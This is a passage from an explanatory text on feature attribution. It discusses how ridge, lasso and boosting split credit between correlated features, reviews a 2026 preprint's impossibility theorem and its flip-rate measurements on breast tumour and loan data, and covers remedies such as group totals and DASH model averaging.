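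Symmetry preservation allows all these results because the model is symmetric only when w = 1. For any other w, the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ, although neither input occurs in the data. For the model 2x₁, the dummy axiom requires x₂ to receive zero. Conditional Shapley values would give each feature z for every w, so they would not show that 2x₁ ignores x₂.

The unequal treatment therefore happens during training, and w depends on the training method. Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the weights. Among the models that fit perfectly, w² + (2 − w)² is smallest at w = 1, so ridge gives the twins equal weights. The model is then symmetric, and the axiom requires equal attributions.

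Lasso regression penalises the absolute values of the weights instead. The penalty |w| + |2 − w| equals 2 for every w from 0 to 2, so which of these models is chosen depends on the algorithm. A common algorithm starts with both weights at zero and adjusts them one at a time, so the first feature gets all the weight. If the columns were in the opposite order, the other twin would receive all the credit.

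Gradient boosting can also favour one of two nearly identical features. It builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that the feature used first gains a lasting advantage, because the remaining errors still fit it slightly better than its twin. In their artificial data, one feature's share of its group's importance grew as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they averaged over independently trained models with the same total number of trees.

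### Why no single ranking suits every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a theorem about rankings of features by importance. The preprint, from May 2026, defines three properties:

- *Faithful*: if a model gives feature j a larger attribution than feature k, the ranking places j above k.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
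- *Complete*: the ranking places one of any two features above the other, so it has no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness axiom, which concerns the sum of the attributions.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives the first a larger attribution and another gives the second a larger one. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. For the twins, the model with w = 1.5 gives x₁ the larger attribution, and the model with w = 0.5 gives it to x₂. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so a ranking with both properties is unfaithful to one of the models.

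The assumption follows from a relabelling argument if the two features are interchangeable in the data and can be swapped in any model of the chosen type. Swapping them in a model that gives them unequal attributions produces an equally accurate model with the attributions reversed. If the training procedure is also symmetric in the two features, both models are equally likely. The theorem does not apply to ridge regression with exact twins, because ridge always gives them equal weights.

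The proof is short enough to check by hand, and the researchers also verified it with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. However, Lean cannot show that the assumptions describe real training, and some of the preprint's more specific claims are doubtful:

- It claims that lasso keeps exactly one feature from every correlated group. This is too strong if the correlation ρ is below 1. Take two standardised features with ρ = 0.5 and true weights of 1, and plenty of data. If we minimise half the mean squared error plus 0.3 times the sum of the absolute weights, both features receive a weight of 0.8.
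- It predicts that a boosted model uses the first feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as the others in its group. For ρ = 0.9 this is about 5.3, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. The researchers add a correction factor and describe their formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

### How often retraining reverses the order

To measure instability, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on breast tumour data, each with a different random seed, and ranked the features by their average absolute Shapley values. The flip rate is how often the order of two features differs between models. At 50%, the order is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

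| Features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

The last pair has a stable order because one feature matters clearly more than the other. Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In real loan data, the researchers found three correlated pairs but no unstable ones.

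They also surveyed 77 public data sets, training 20 models on each. In 68% of the data sets, at least one correlated pair had a flip rate above 10%. In a simulation of loan decisions, 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants received a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models was used to explain the decision.

Some of the measured instability came from the test sets and the explanation method rather than the models. In the breast tumour experiment, each run used a different test set, and 162 of the 435 pairs of features had flip rates above 10%. With a fixed test set, the number fell to 102. For neural networks, the number was 380, but these explanations relied on random sampling. Explaining a single network 20 times with different samples produced only 47 unstable pairs, so most of the instability in the neural networks came from retraining.

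Two of the preprint's experiments appear to conflict. Both use features with a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differ by 0.2, but one reports a flip rate of 48% and the other reports no flips. Independent replication would help to settle such questions, but the companion paper on first-mover bias is by the same three researchers. Work by others supports the general finding that equally accurate models can have different explanations, and *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) also starts from this finding. However, it does not confirm the specific flip rates.

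### Group totals, ties and averages

The simplest remedy is to report the total for a group of correlated features. The twins' attributions add up to 2z whatever w is, so the total is stable even when the individual shares are not. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting this total with a warning that the order within the group is unstable.

They also propose DASH, which averages the attributions over many independently trained models. If w and 2 − w are equally likely for the twins, each feature's average attribution approaches z. This restores equality in the same way as averaging over orders or baselines. But retraining with new seeds does not help if the same twin always gets the larger attribution, for instance because its column comes first. The analyst would then have to shuffle the columns as well.

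The twins' average attributions will rarely be exactly equal over a finite number of models. If lasso gives all the weight to either twin with equal probability, the gap between their averages over 25 models has a standard deviation of 0.4z. DASH therefore needs a rule for declaring a tie, and the preprint suggests treating two features as tied if the gap is less than 1.96 standard errors.

When two features differ slightly in importance, it may be necessary to average over many models. For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate was still about 30% with averages of 25 models. The preprint reports 0% for averages of 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so these averages probably all used the same ones. The preprint's formula suggests that it takes about 120 models to bring the flip rate down to 5%.

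The models need no special design. In the companion paper's tests on artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found that retraining with different seeds and averaging scored about 0.98 for stability, almost the same as the full DASH procedure. Explaining the best single model, which is the usual practice, scored 0.958. A single model with as many trees as all the DASH models combined scored 0.938.

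An average over models no longer explains the model in use. If that model is 2x₁, the average credits x₂ with about z even though the model doesn't use it. This may suit a scientist who wants to know which measurements are informative, but it could mislead a developer looking for a bug. For debugging, the preprint recommends reporting the single model's attributions alongside the average, with a warning that retraining could change them.
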